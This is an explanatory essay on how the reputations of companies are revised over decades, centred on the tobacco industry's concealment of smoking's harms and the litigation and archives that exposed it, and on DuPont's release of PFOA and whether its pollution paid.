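# How the reputations of transformative technology companies are revised over decades

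## What does it mean for a company's reputation to be revised, and who revises it?

A company's reputation is what a particular group of people believes about its ability and conduct, and that belief can change decades after the conduct. In January 1990, *Fortune*'s annual poll of more than 8,000 senior executives, outside directors and financial analysts ranked Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, second among America's most admired large companies (Deseret News, *Merck tops the list of most admired U.S. businesses again*). In August 2006, a federal judge found that Philip Morris and its main competitors had deceived the public about smoking for more than fifty years, including the year of the poll (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*).

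The question matters in practice to the people who run AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these people have compared themselves with the makers of the atomic bomb, and anyone who draws that comparison is already thinking about how later generations will judge them. Whether that thought should restrain them depends partly on how soon such judgements came in older industries and whether they affected the people who had made the decisions.

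### Reputation and collective memory

The sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who supplied much of the vocabulary of this subject, defines a reputation as "a shared, established image" and distinguishes it from one individual's opinion of another, in a passage quoted in Vivian's review of Fine's *Difficult Reputations* (2001). A shared image belongs to a particular group, and groups differ. *Fortune*'s raters came from business. They scored companies on eight attributes, listed in The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co "Most Admired" US Firm* (1993), which included quality of management, financial soundness and value as a long-term investment. Only one of the eight covered community and environmental responsibility, so a firm that sold a lethal product very well could score well on most of the list. The raters and the judge were assessing different things in 2006, the year of the ruling, when Philip Morris's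 parent company, Altria, still scored 8.05 out of 10 in the tobacco section of CNNMoney's *America's Most Admired Companies*.

Rankings also change for reasons that have little to do with the past. IBM ranked first from the start of the *Fortune* poll until early 1987, when it fell to seventh, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Merck & Co. Most Admired Firm, Fortune Survey Finds*. That drop didn't require anyone to reassess IBM's history. A revision is a narrower kind of change, in which people judge a company's past actions differently.

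A company's reputation can be revised through collective memory, the version of a past event that a group shares and rebuilds to suit its present concerns. *The Past, History, and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Phillips, Schrempf-Stirling and Stutz, 2020) describes arguments over a company's past as dormant while people agree about it. New evidence can revive them, as when the Berlin Wall fell and files emerged on what businesses had done in East Germany. A change in values can also revive them without any new facts. *The past as corporate social responsibility* (2023), a later chapter by the same scholars, gives the example of worldwide arguments over statues and memorials, where the deeds had long been public but people had come to see them differently. The chapter adds that even the powerful cannot make history whatever they like, because surviving documents and physical traces restrict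 the stories anyone can tell.

### Courts, public opinion and historians

Courts apply the narrowest standard. A judge asks whether a named defendant broke a particular law, on evidence the defendant can challenge, and answers in a public ruling. The Justice Department sued the cigarette makers in September 1999, and nearly seven years later, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler published a 1,653-page ruling. She found the smallest defendant, Liggett, not liable, a distinction that phrases like "Big Tobacco" obscure. Her sanctions were minor, however. An appeals court had held in February 2005 that the civil racketeering law could restrain future fraud but not punish past fraud, so the government could not recover the $280 billion in profits it sought. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette marketing, ordered the companies to publish corrective statements,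 and wrote that she "unfortunately" could do no more.

Public opinion is quicker and has no rules of evidence. Polls and company rankings record it, but only among the people surveyed. It also shows in the honours that institutions give and take back. When HealthSouth, a large American operator of rehabilitation hospitals, fell into an accounting scandal in 2003, its new managers took the name of the former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, off the company's conference centre. But what people believe about someone's character doesn't always determine what they do. *Hail to the Crook?* (Fine, 1996), an essay in the magazine Reason, cites a summer 1996 poll in which 63 percent of respondents said they were "not confident" of President Bill Clinton's honesty. Voters re-elected him that November.

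Historians come last, usually after the participants have gone, and they can weigh a whole career or industry, whereas a court must keep to the charges. Their verdicts appear in textbooks, biographies and polls of the profession, and can reverse the public's. Fine recalls that Americans thoroughly disliked Woodrow Wilson by the end of his presidency, but that historians later ranked him as near-great, out of sympathy for a fellow academic who had sought world peace through the League of Nations. Fine also reports that most historians call themselves liberals and Democrats, and that Democratic presidents have done better in their polls. Time alone therefore does not remove bias. Historians of companies face a further difficulty because the firm often owns the archive. Siemens, the German engineering group, opened its records to historians only after a corruption scandal broke in 2006, and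 it commissioned the history itself. According to Phillips and colleagues, settling the court cases had not been enough to restore its standing.

The three verdicts are not fully independent, because courts supply much of the evidence for the other two. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a company must hand over internal documents, lawyers obtain memos that journalists could not get by asking. The legal scholar Roy Shapira examined twenty years of Pulitzer-winning investigations for the book *Law and Reputation* (2020) and found that court papers and other legal sources were more often than not the key source, according to Shapira's summary of the book. Kessler's ruling also required the cigarette makers to keep their litigation documents public for fifteen years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). When a regulator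 instead accepts a large fine and lets the documents stay private, outsiders learn little. Shapira considers this a more serious weakness of settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, than the size of the fines.

### Reputational entrepreneurs and the case of Warren Harding

Evidence changes a reputation only when somebody takes it up. Fine calls such a person a *reputational entrepreneur*, meaning someone with a motive and a platform who works to establish how others remember a person or a firm. The motive may be money, a political party's advantage, or simply the wish to tell a good story.

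Fine's main example is Warren Harding, the American president who died in office in August 1923. Harding was popular and seemed likely to win re-election. His administration had created the Bureau of the Budget, negotiated the first international reduction of armaments and pressed the steel industry to end the twelve-hour day. Within months of his death, the Teapot Dome scandal broke. Albert Fall, Harding's interior secretary, had taken bribes from oilmen over federal oil leases in Wyoming that the government sold without competitive bidding. By Fine's account, Harding knew nothing of the bribes, and the scandal implicated no other official.

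On this account, Harding's reputation was ruined because everyone with a platform had a reason to attack him or keep quiet. Democrats wanted to use the scandal in the 1924 elections. Calvin Coolidge, Harding's Republican successor, might have defended him but had more to gain from keeping his distance, and was still refusing to dedicate Harding's mausoleum well after the elections. Journalists and historians who disliked the administration's small-government policies could use its failures to argue against those policies. Harding was dead and could not reply. The release of his papers in the 1960s led some historians to argue that he had been a more capable president than his reputation suggested, but the general view barely changed.

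Fine's essay is itself a modest piece of reputational entrepreneurship. It appeared in a libertarian magazine in an election year and praises the Harding and Coolidge administrations for limiting the growth of government. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, still defends Harding, drawing on a 1969 history by Robert Murray. But the mechanism works whether or not Harding was a good president, because it requires only that the people who stand to gain from one version of a reputation outnumber or outlast those who stand to gain from another.

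Companies fit the pattern with one large difference. Unlike a dead president, a company that survives can keep paying people to defend its past. Former executives cannot count on that defence. HealthSouth's new managers treated Scrushy much as Coolidge treated Harding, and for the same reason. They removed "all traces" of him from headquarters and the website and closed the company museum, and the firm went on to rebuild its reputation. *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues, 2016) opens with this case as an example of *forgetting work*, a firm's deliberate effort to make its wrongdoing fade from collective memory.

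The same paper describes how a community can resist such effort by keeping the memory of a harm alive. These communities can form when a company does serious harm, the harm draws attention, and people agree on whom to blame. Members may include employees, neighbours, journalists, regulators and campaigners, many of whom were nowhere near the event. They sustain the memory through stories, ceremonies, archives, ruined factories and monuments, such as those that once stood near Australian steelworks for workers killed in accidents. Most members are fairly passive, and the few active "rememberers" who retell the story tend to run short of money and organisation long before the company does. Mena and colleagues offer this as a theory illustrated with cases, and they do not measure how often such communities succeed. The theory does suggest that a harm is more likely to be remembered if it leaves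 behind a compact group of people with documents and a date to commemorate than if its effects are spread thinly over strangers.

### Why present managers answer for their predecessors

When people revise their judgment of a company's past conduct, the managers who have to answer for it were often still at school when it took place. In *Historic Corporate Social Responsibility*, Schrempf-Stirling, Palazzo and Phillips (2016) asked what could justify this. The paper began when its lead author learned of IBM's involvement in the Holocaust, according to Muggeridge's profile *Dr. Judith Schrempf-Stirling and Dr. Robert Phillips* (2015).

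The case for historic corporate social responsibility, as Phillips and colleagues restate it in their 2023 chapter, has two steps. First, a company is a single moral actor that persists across generations of staff, a premise they admit is open to dispute. Second, its present managers are stewards of resources that their predecessors accumulated, so when they take over the brand, the plants and the capital, they also take over the history of how the company came by them. Phillips and colleagues also gather from earlier work several considerations for weighing complaints about the past: how grave and how lasting the harm was, whether the company intended it, whether it has put things right, and what people at the time could have known. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, makes the last of these hard to judge fairly.

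The obvious objection to punishing a company for past wrongdoing is that the people who acted are gone. Quiggin's blog post *Limiting limited liability* (2004) notes that reparations come out of the company's treasury, so the cost falls on today's shareholders, who did nothing wrong, while the directors responsible are in most such cases long dead. Quiggin finds this plausible, but argues that if a company cannot deserve punishment, it becomes hard to defend limited liability, which protects shareholders from owing more than they invested, at least when it comes to penalties for wrongdoing. American criminal law has so far not accepted the objection. A company that buys, merges with or splits off from a guilty one inherits the liability, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, even though largely innocent shareholders and employees bear the burden.

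Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, looks for a principled way to decide whether today's company is the same one that committed a past crime. This is a version of the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, and companies raise it constantly because they merge, divide and change their managers. Diamantis proposes that the company is the same if, and only if, it keeps the organisational failing that led to the crime. On this test, a firm still deserves punishment if it has replaced all its staff and kept the failing, but not if it has truly corrected the failing, whatever its name.

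The theory covers only punishment, and Diamantis says that compensating victims needs a different approach. That seems right, and separating blame from repayment eases much of the disagreement. A company that still holds the proceeds of a harm can owe money to the people it hurt even if no one who works there now is guilty. This does not solve the shareholder problem, because investors who sold before the harm came to light kept their gains, and the people who bought from them pay.

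### When a bad record costs a company anything

A company can have a terrible record without its reputation suffering. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) list four conditions that must hold before reputation can deter a polluter. Their main case is DuPont, a chemical company that released the toxic chemical PFOA around its West Virginia plant for six decades. *Fortune*'s raters ranked DuPont tenth in the magazine's 1990 poll of company reputations.

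- **Revelation:** someone outside must learn the facts. A family living beside a DuPont landfill came to suspect the company only because all their animals suddenly died.
- **Diffusion:** the facts must spread. Local journalists would not touch the story, and national reporters arrived once a lawsuit had produced documents they could safely quote.
- **Certification:** people must believe what they hear. A journal accepted and then withdrew a study of PFOA's effects on residents, and DuPont has since made a point of its never having appeared.
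- **Motivation:** enough of the people who matter to the firm must act. After Kessler's ruling the tobacco companies' share prices all hit new highs, as FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* records.

Beliefs about a company are fragile because most people cannot inspect it for themselves. In *Evaluating Organizations in an Age of Absurdity*, Gardberg et al. (2026) stress that people depend on intermediaries who would face consequences for spreading falsehoods. Where such intermediaries are weak, true accusations are hard to tell from false ones.

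Shapira's 2020 book had a different fourth condition, attribution, which requires customers or investors to blame the failing on a deep flaw that is likely to recur rather than on bad luck. The change from attribution to motivation matters for industries whose damage falls on outsiders, because an investor may be sure that a polluter will go on polluting and still see no reason to sell. Shapira and Zingales cite finance research which finds that companies suffer little loss of reputation for harming third parties, meaning people who are not their customers, workers or investors. Cheating customers does more damage to a company's reputation, because customers can leave.

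A historian can still condemn a company even if no one sells a share, because the historian needs only the facts and reasons to believe them. Condemnation also does not always reach someone whose career it could affect. In an earlier essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (2015), Shapira describes a case in which a court in Delaware, where much of America's corporate litigation takes place, sharply criticised individuals who had already left the company, while the firm and its current managers kept their reputations intact.

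## What turned the tobacco companies from respected firms into proven deceivers?

The American cigarette companies lost their standing in two stages, about thirty years apart. By 1964 scientists had shown that smoking causes lung cancer, which hurt the reputation of cigarettes more than that of the companies. Philip Morris still came second in *Fortune*'s poll in 1990. The second stage began in 1994, when leaks and then lawsuits exposed internal papers showing what executives had known while denying the danger.

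### The denial and the Surgeon General's report

In December 1953 the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Medical journals had begun to publish strong evidence against cigarettes, and John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, joined the meeting, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*. The companies were rivals, and any one might have won customers by hinting that its brand was less dangerous, but they agreed not to do this. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Justice Department brief that summarises the later court findings for the Supreme Court, dates the conspiracy from this meeting.

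On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research by scientists of high repute. The court later found that by then they had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

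The research committee the companies set up also gave them a way to amplify the scientists who doubted the link. Hill had persuaded the chief executives that funding science for this purpose would serve them better than shunning it, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts. They chose Clarence Little, a former head of the American Cancer Society, to run the committee. He directed no substantial research into the cancer question, according to a history of the industry cited in The American Prospect's *Bearing Witness Tobacco* (2001). The companies' public pledges later made fraud much easier to prove than if they had kept quiet, because anyone who obtained their files could compare them with the pledges.

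In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that cigarette smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men" and outweighed all other factors. The evidence for women was thinner but pointed the same way. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* points out that people easily forget the report raised these concerns about a major industry that was then respected. Many hoped that safer cigarettes would follow. The Surgeon General and the president of the American Medical Association suggested pipes or cigars to smokers who would not quit, and cigar sales boomed.

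Legislators could use the report, and warning labels appeared on packets in 1966. But according to The American Prospect, the industry came to support weak warnings as a defence against future lawsuits, since a customer who had read the warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

### Why proof of harm did not settle blame

Smokers and their families sued for decades and kept losing. At first the companies told juries that scientists still disagreed about whether smoking caused cancer. Later they argued nearly the opposite, that everybody had always known it did, so smokers had only themselves to blame. *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, a 2010 article in The Nation by the historian Jon Wiener, describes the switch. The second argument still worked in 1994, when a Louisiana jury rejected the claim of Gere Covert, a lawyer whose wife had smoked for years and died of lung cancer.

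Medical research could not defeat both of the tobacco companies' arguments, that the science was uncertain and that smokers were responsible for their own choices. As the evidence that cigarettes kill people grew stronger and better known, the companies could more easily say that smokers had made an informed choice. The medical historian Allan Brandt observes in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that claims of scientific uncertainty lead to claims of individual responsibility. Research also could not show what executives believed when they denied the harm. A jury had more reason to blame a company that had known more than its customers and misled them, and the proof of that was in the company's own files.

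### The documents come out

In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee, under oath, that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later an anonymous sender mailed internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven, to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The original Brown & Williamson collection held 1,381 documents, about 9,000 pages, according to Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*.

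The first research based on the industry's internal papers appeared in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* treats its publication as the point when public health bodies stopped seeing the industry as a possible partner. The papers explained much that had puzzled them. A British company's 1989 planning document, for example, showed that the industry knew voluntary limits on its marketing did not work. The industry promoted them because they kept binding rules away and gave it access to ministers.

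The papers were most useful to the American states, which were suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' usual appeal to personal responsibility fitted these suits badly, because the states had not chosen to smoke. The companies still tried a version of it when union health funds and insurers brought similar suits. The Yale political scientist Theodore Marmor gave evidence that these organisations had enough public information to make their own decisions. In November 1998, the companies settled with forty-six states. The Nation puts the total at $246 billion, including four other states that had settled separately. The settlement obliged the companies to put their documents online. A federal appeals court later found that they began to evade, and at times violate, its other terms "almost immediately after signing the agreement".

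The Justice Department's 1999 racketeering case turned this material into court findings. Judge Kessler admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits, heard 84 witnesses in person and read written testimony from 162 more. She set out more than 4,000 findings of fact. One concerned why the companies insisted that the science was an "open question". A senior Philip Morris executive had explained that this would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

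The appeal shows why internal documents were so important. A large company may employ a chemist who knows that a product is dangerous and a spokesman who sincerely denies it. The appeals judges doubted that combining what different employees knew could prove fraud. They did not have to decide this, because the evidence allowed Kessler to infer that the same senior people had known the facts and approved the false statements. Most of the statements at issue came from chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, and Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such people had not known the statements were false.

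At trial, the companies argued that their 1954 pledges were sincere and that they had kept them. On appeal, their lawyers said they disagreed with the findings of fact but were not challenging them. This was less of an admission than it seems, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Still, the companies had every reason to challenge any finding they could show to be wrong. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* records that the appeals court upheld almost all of the liability ruling in May 2009 and that the Supreme Court declined to hear either side in June 2010.

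The companies then fought over the wording and placement of the corrections Kessler had ordered. The first appeared in newspapers on 24 November 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017), nearly sixty-four years after the Frank Statement. They ran in more than fifty papers over four months and on television for a year.

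### The archive

UCSF opened a permanent public archive of the tobacco industry's papers in 2002. The tobacco collection now holds over 14 million items, according to the UCSF Library. The wider library has added papers from other industries, including drug makers, and by Glantz's count it contained 24,182,266 documents, or 136.5 million pages, on 29 May 2025.

Researchers search the archive by name, date and phrase, much as they would a newspaper database. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, a history of the label warning Americans that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes, is typical. It draws on searches covering 1964 to 1990 for legislators and their aides, for industry and health lobbyists, and for words such as "snuff", "harmless" and "not safe". The companies also filed press reports, bills and their opponents' papers, so the archive contains a good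 deal about the people who fought them. The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023) counted 1,145 publications that cite its documents.

Journalists also use the archive of industry documents. In May 2024 the health news site STAT reported that two New York University professors who had defended vaping had not disclosed ties to Juul, the e-cigarette company. Several journals then issued clarifications, according to *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million* (Glantz, 2024). Juul was founded long after the Frank Statement, and its papers became public within a few years, compared with forty for the cigarette makers, because state governments suing it followed the tobacco precedent.

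### What the public came to believe

In the week after the Frank Statement appeared, Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and it repeated the question for decades. It did not ask who was to blame for smokers' illnesses until the 1990s. The table combines its results with later figures from McDonald's *Up in Smoke* and Morales's *Most Americans Consider Smoking Very Harmful*.

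| Poll | Smoking is a cause of lung cancer | Smokers mostly or completely to blame | Companies mostly or completely to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 41% | – | – |
| May 1960 | 50% | – | – |
| July 1969 | 70% | – | – |
| June 1981 | 83% | – | – |
| July 1990 | 94% | – | – |
| May 1997 | – | 64% | 25% |
| September 1999 | 92% | 55% | 30% |
| July 2003 | – | 67% | – |
| July 2008 | – | 66% | – |

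Belief in the cancer link rose slowly in the 1950s, jumped in the decade of the Surgeon General's report, and was close to universal by 1990. Yet two-thirds of Americans still held smokers, rather than the companies, mainly responsible in 2008, two years after Kessler's ruling. In the 2003 poll, 70 percent of smokers accepted most or all of the blame themselves.

The two series barely overlap, so they cannot show whether people blamed the companies even less in 1960. Gallup's report also gives two dates for the first blame reading, 1994 in its text and 1997 in its table. The one reading that favours the critics was taken in September 1999, in the week the Justice Department sued, when accusations against the companies were in the news. If the lawsuit caused the dip, its effect was gone by 2003.

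Yet people who blamed smokers could also want the companies held to account. In that 1999 poll, 51 percent sided with the Justice Department over its lawsuit and 42 percent with the companies. A person can consistently think that a smoker should have quit and that the manufacturer should not have lied. The question about blame asks people to choose between the two, and only 10 to 13 percent volunteered "equally" instead.

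### Historians on the witness stand

To use the "common knowledge" defence, which holds that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, the companies needed witnesses who could tell a jury what people knew in 1955. In 1984 the industry's law firms formed a committee to find such witnesses, and it
turned to historians. Wiener counted forty historians who had testified for the companies by 2010 and three who had testified against them. In *Trials and Tribulations*, Rosner (2009) counts fifty-seven who had worked for the industry in some capacity.

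Stephen Ambrose, famous for bestsellers about the Second World War, testified in the Covert case in Louisiana. He cited nineteenth-century temperance campaigns, old slang such as "coffin nails" and the many news stories of the 1950s and 1960s. He told the jury that by the time warning labels appeared, a person would have had to be "deaf and blind" not to know the risks. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medicine at Washington University in St. Louis, testified more narrowly about when doctors began to suspect that smoking was harmful and when they agreed that it was. He called this purely historical testimony and told Wiener that he had hoped the industry would lose, but "considered it honorable to stand up for doing history properly". Michael Parrish of the University of California, San Diego, who had smoked for twenty years and quit, thought plaintiffs should accept more personal responsibility.

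John Burnham, a historian who had consulted in several tobacco cases, gave the fullest defence of these witnesses in History News Network's *In Defense of Historians as Expert Witnesses*. He argued that courts ask experts specific questions, and that an expert who answers honestly serves the court whichever side pays. Rich defendants, in his view, have the same right to a defence as poor ones. He said that publishing lists of names damages careers without answering anyone's evidence, and compared the practice to McCarthyism. He also accused the critics of judging people of the 1950s by today's standards.

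Hindsight can distort judgments of the tobacco companies, as one of the industry's main critics partly conceded. Brandt, who testified for the government in the racketeering case, accepted under questioning that some prominent researchers still doubted the link between smoking and cancer after the Surgeon General had implicated smoking in 1959. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* quoted him as saying, "There was a group of skeptics." He nonetheless described the industry as "rogue".

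Critics mainly fault the industry's historians for what they left out. Louis Kyriakoudes, a historian who testifies for smokers, studied the testimony of eighteen of them in twenty-seven trials. They had read newspapers, schoolbooks and opinion polls but avoided the companies' own archives, and so described a past in which "the tobacco industry all but ceases to exist". Some said they had deliberately considered only what the public could have seen, but the public also saw the industry's advertisements and denials. Birte Pfleger, a graduate student who searched old newspapers for one of these historians in 2002, told Wiener that she had found advertisements presenting smoking as glamorous, and that the historian did not want them. Richard Abrams, a historian at Berkeley, had some sympathy with the companies' case for the years after 1965. He asked to see their files before agreeing to testify,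 and when their lawyers refused, he turned the work down.

The clearest error by the industry's witnesses was their use of a Gallup poll from June 1954. They often cited its finding that 90 percent of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. Only 39 percent in the same poll said they believed it. Gallup officials objected in 1998, calling one historian's use of the 90 percent figure an "egregious error", according to KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court*. The companies told juries that the public had known of the danger, after spending heavily to persuade people not to believe the warnings.

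Both sides were paid, so payment is no reason to trust one over the other. Ludmerer estimated his earnings from the work at perhaps $500,000. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who testifies for smokers, averaged about $40,000 a year over twelve years. He also had to fight subpoenas for his emails and an unfinished book, and a charge of witness tampering that the companies' lawyers dropped after the emails showed nothing improper. Burnham is right that a defendant is entitled to expert witnesses, but that does not make their evidence sound, and the critics have much better evidence about what the public believed.

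Juries have nevertheless found the defence persuasive. Proctor thinks it has helped the companies limit damages, because people in a courtroom struggle to forget what they now know about smoking. It has also succeeded in South Korea, where the Supreme Court held that press reports from the 1960s to the 1990s had made the risks widely known, so the cigarettes were not defective for lack of a warning. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that many smokers start as children and are addicted before they understand the danger.

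### How concealment added to the liability

In *Remembering to Forget* (2019), Diego Coraiola and Robbin Derry call the tobacco industry's conduct a case of forgetting work. They conclude that such work can help companies as long as the public doesn't know about the deceit. If the strategy becomes public, it turns into a "compounded liability", because people then hold the company responsible for both the original wrong and the effort to hide it.

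Their study also explains why the secret was hard to keep. The companies had to keep up the same story for decades while their staff changed, so each generation of employees had to learn what to deny. An informant they quote describes big black binders in which "everything was scripted" and which employees treated as their Bible. Concealment on this scale requires good records, which a court can demand in discovery.

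Kessler's ruling fits the idea of a compounded liability. Selling a dangerous product was legal, and she mostly condemned the companies for concealment: they lied about the health effects, suppressed research, destroyed documents and abused the legal system. If they had admitted the danger in 1954, they would have sold fewer cigarettes, but the government would have had no fifty-year fraud to prosecute.

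It is much less clear whether concealment was a mistake from the companies' point of view. They had forty years of sales before the documents came out, and the D.C. Circuit let them keep the profits in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The states' settlement was expensive, but the executives who chose the strategy in 1953 had left long before anyone paid it. The evidence is also selective, because Coraiola and Derry studied an industry that was caught, and nobody can count the companies whose forgetting work succeeded.

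### Where the companies stand now

In 2022 the companies agreed to the last of Kessler's remedies in the federal case, signs beside the cigarette displays in about 200,000 shops, as the Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* announced. The signs were displayed from 1 October 2023 to 30 June 2025, after sixteen years of litigation over them, according to Tobacco Control Laws. Individual smokers kept suing after the 1998 settlement. In Florida, where courts broke up a class action but let its members rely on the original jury's findings, thousands brought their own cases. The results of individual suits have varied widely. A Fort Lauderdale jury awarded $300 million in 2009, while a Californian award of $28 billion against Philip Morris shrank to $13.8 million after appeals and a retrial.

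The companies' reputation for deceit is well established among scholars. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes their campaign as the model that other industries copied to cast doubt on evidence of harm. Their American market has also shrunk. According to Gallup's *Tobacco Smoking*, the share of Americans who smoke cigarettes has fallen from 45 percent in 1954 to 11 percent today, which matches the record low.

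But the companies still trade lawfully, and regulators still consider their health claims. The American parent, by then renamed Altria, spun off Philip Morris International in 2008. On 22 January 2026 a scientific panel of the Food and Drug Administration met to discuss whether Philip Morris International may advertise its ZYN nicotine pouches as less risky than cigarettes. In *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*, Glantz complained that the agency had broken the law by not letting the panel vote.

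## Why did the cost of DuPont's pollution never reach the people who chose it?

By 2017 DuPont had committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, settlements and health studies over PFOA, the toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. The money came from the company, not from the managers who had decided in 1984 to keep releasing the chemical. Most of them had retired or died before the story reached the national press, and newspapers did not link the rest to it. The tobacco executives of 1953 escaped in much the same way. DuPont's managers, however, wrote down what it would have cost to cut the pollution, and Shapira and Zingales use that figure to work out whether the decision was profitable.

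### What DuPont knew in May 1984

PFOA steadies the chemical reaction that produces Teflon. It does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M in 1951 and used it at Washington Works, a plant on the Ohio River near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the river, the air, and landfills from which it seeped into wells.

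DuPont's scientists learned of the danger in stages. In the early 1960s the chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of the decade DuPont knew that PFOA persists in the body. In 1981 3M sent DuPont a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats had developed defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had the same kinds of defects. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but under DuPont's own guidelines a rate of 20 percent was alarming. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

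In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of nine business units met the chief toxicologist and other legal and scientific staff at headquarters to decide whether to stop using PFOA, install equipment to reduce the emissions, or continue as before. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared for a very profitable business and chose to continue as before. DuPont later more than doubled its production.

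The people at the meeting do not appear to have known that they were poisoning a town. The memo, which Shapira and Zingales have posted online with nine other internal documents, recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. It also left out important findings that other parts of the company already had. Shapira and Zingales accept that the managers were uncertain about the harm, but criticize DuPont for repeatedly choosing not to reduce that uncertainty. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

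### Whether polluting paid

Shapira and Zingales treat the 1984 decision as a gamble on behalf of shareholders. On the standard economic theory of deterrence, a company that cares only about money pollutes when

B > p × (L + R)

where B is what it gains by polluting, p is the chance that someone catches it, L is the legal penalty and R is the cost of a damaged reputation. All the amounts must be in present value, meaning what a future payment was worth in 1984 after discounting at an interest rate.

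An incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to the memo. Treasury bills paid 9.8 percent at the time and people expected inflation of 4.2 percent, so the interest rate after inflation was 5.6 percent. Because running costs rise with prices, this is the right rate for valuing them. The present value of running the incinerator forever was therefore $1 million divided by 0.056, or $17.86 million, and construction brings the total to $18.86 million.

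The harm to other people was far greater. Shapira and Zingales count only the 70,000 residents of the six nearest water districts and only six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA. They use the low end of the panel's estimates, which still comes to 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year, and value a lost life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars. The total is $369 million, about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. The estimate leaves out environmental damage and any harm to people who lived further away. Even if it were ten times too high, the incinerator would have been worth building for society.

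For DuPont, the relevant comparison was with the penalties. West Virginia fined the company $200,000 in 1997. In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million and also agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring valued at about $350 million. It paid the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) another $16.5 million that year for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2017 it settled some 3,500 personal injury suits for $670 million. These sums do not rise with inflation, so they are discounted at the full 9.8 percent a year. In 1984, the 2005 commitments were worth about $66 million and the 2017 settlement about $31 million. With the 1997 fine, the total is $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million.

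Leaving reputation aside, the $18.8 million incinerator was worth building only if the chance of being caught and paying $100 million was above about 19 percent. DuPont's managers thought that replacing PFOA altogether would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion. By that estimate, even a company certain of being caught would have been better off financially if it kept using PFOA and paid the $100 million later.

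Delay explains most of this result. At a 9.8 percent discount rate, a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, not the $100 million that Shapira and Zingales give. Their ratio of roughly ten to one does fit the penalties DuPont actually incurred, because so much of the value came from penalties incurred in 2005. If every payment had come due ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth about $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have dropped to 7.4 percent.

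### Why the chance of being caught looked small

American law relied heavily on chemical companies to report the risks of their own chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals such as PFOA unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence. In 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties to firms that disclosed risks they should already have reported. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

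The way DuPont was caught also suggests that its managers had little reason to expect it. The Tennants, the farming family whose animals died beside a DuPont landfill, found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Bilott usually defended chemical companies, so he knew how to search their files, and he noticed one passing reference to an obscure substance among tens of thousands of documents. His large firm also paid him a salary during nearly twenty years of litigation. Few lawyers who are paid only when they win could have afforded to continue that long.

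DuPont had taught its staff not to write down what they knew about PFOA, and one of its in-house lawyers ran workshops on this. But email was new enough that even he did not realise the company's servers kept everything. He wrote to friends and family that the affair was "about to hit the fan" and complained that the company preferred saving money to doing what was right. The emails helped Bilott defeat DuPont's attempts to have the class action dismissed.

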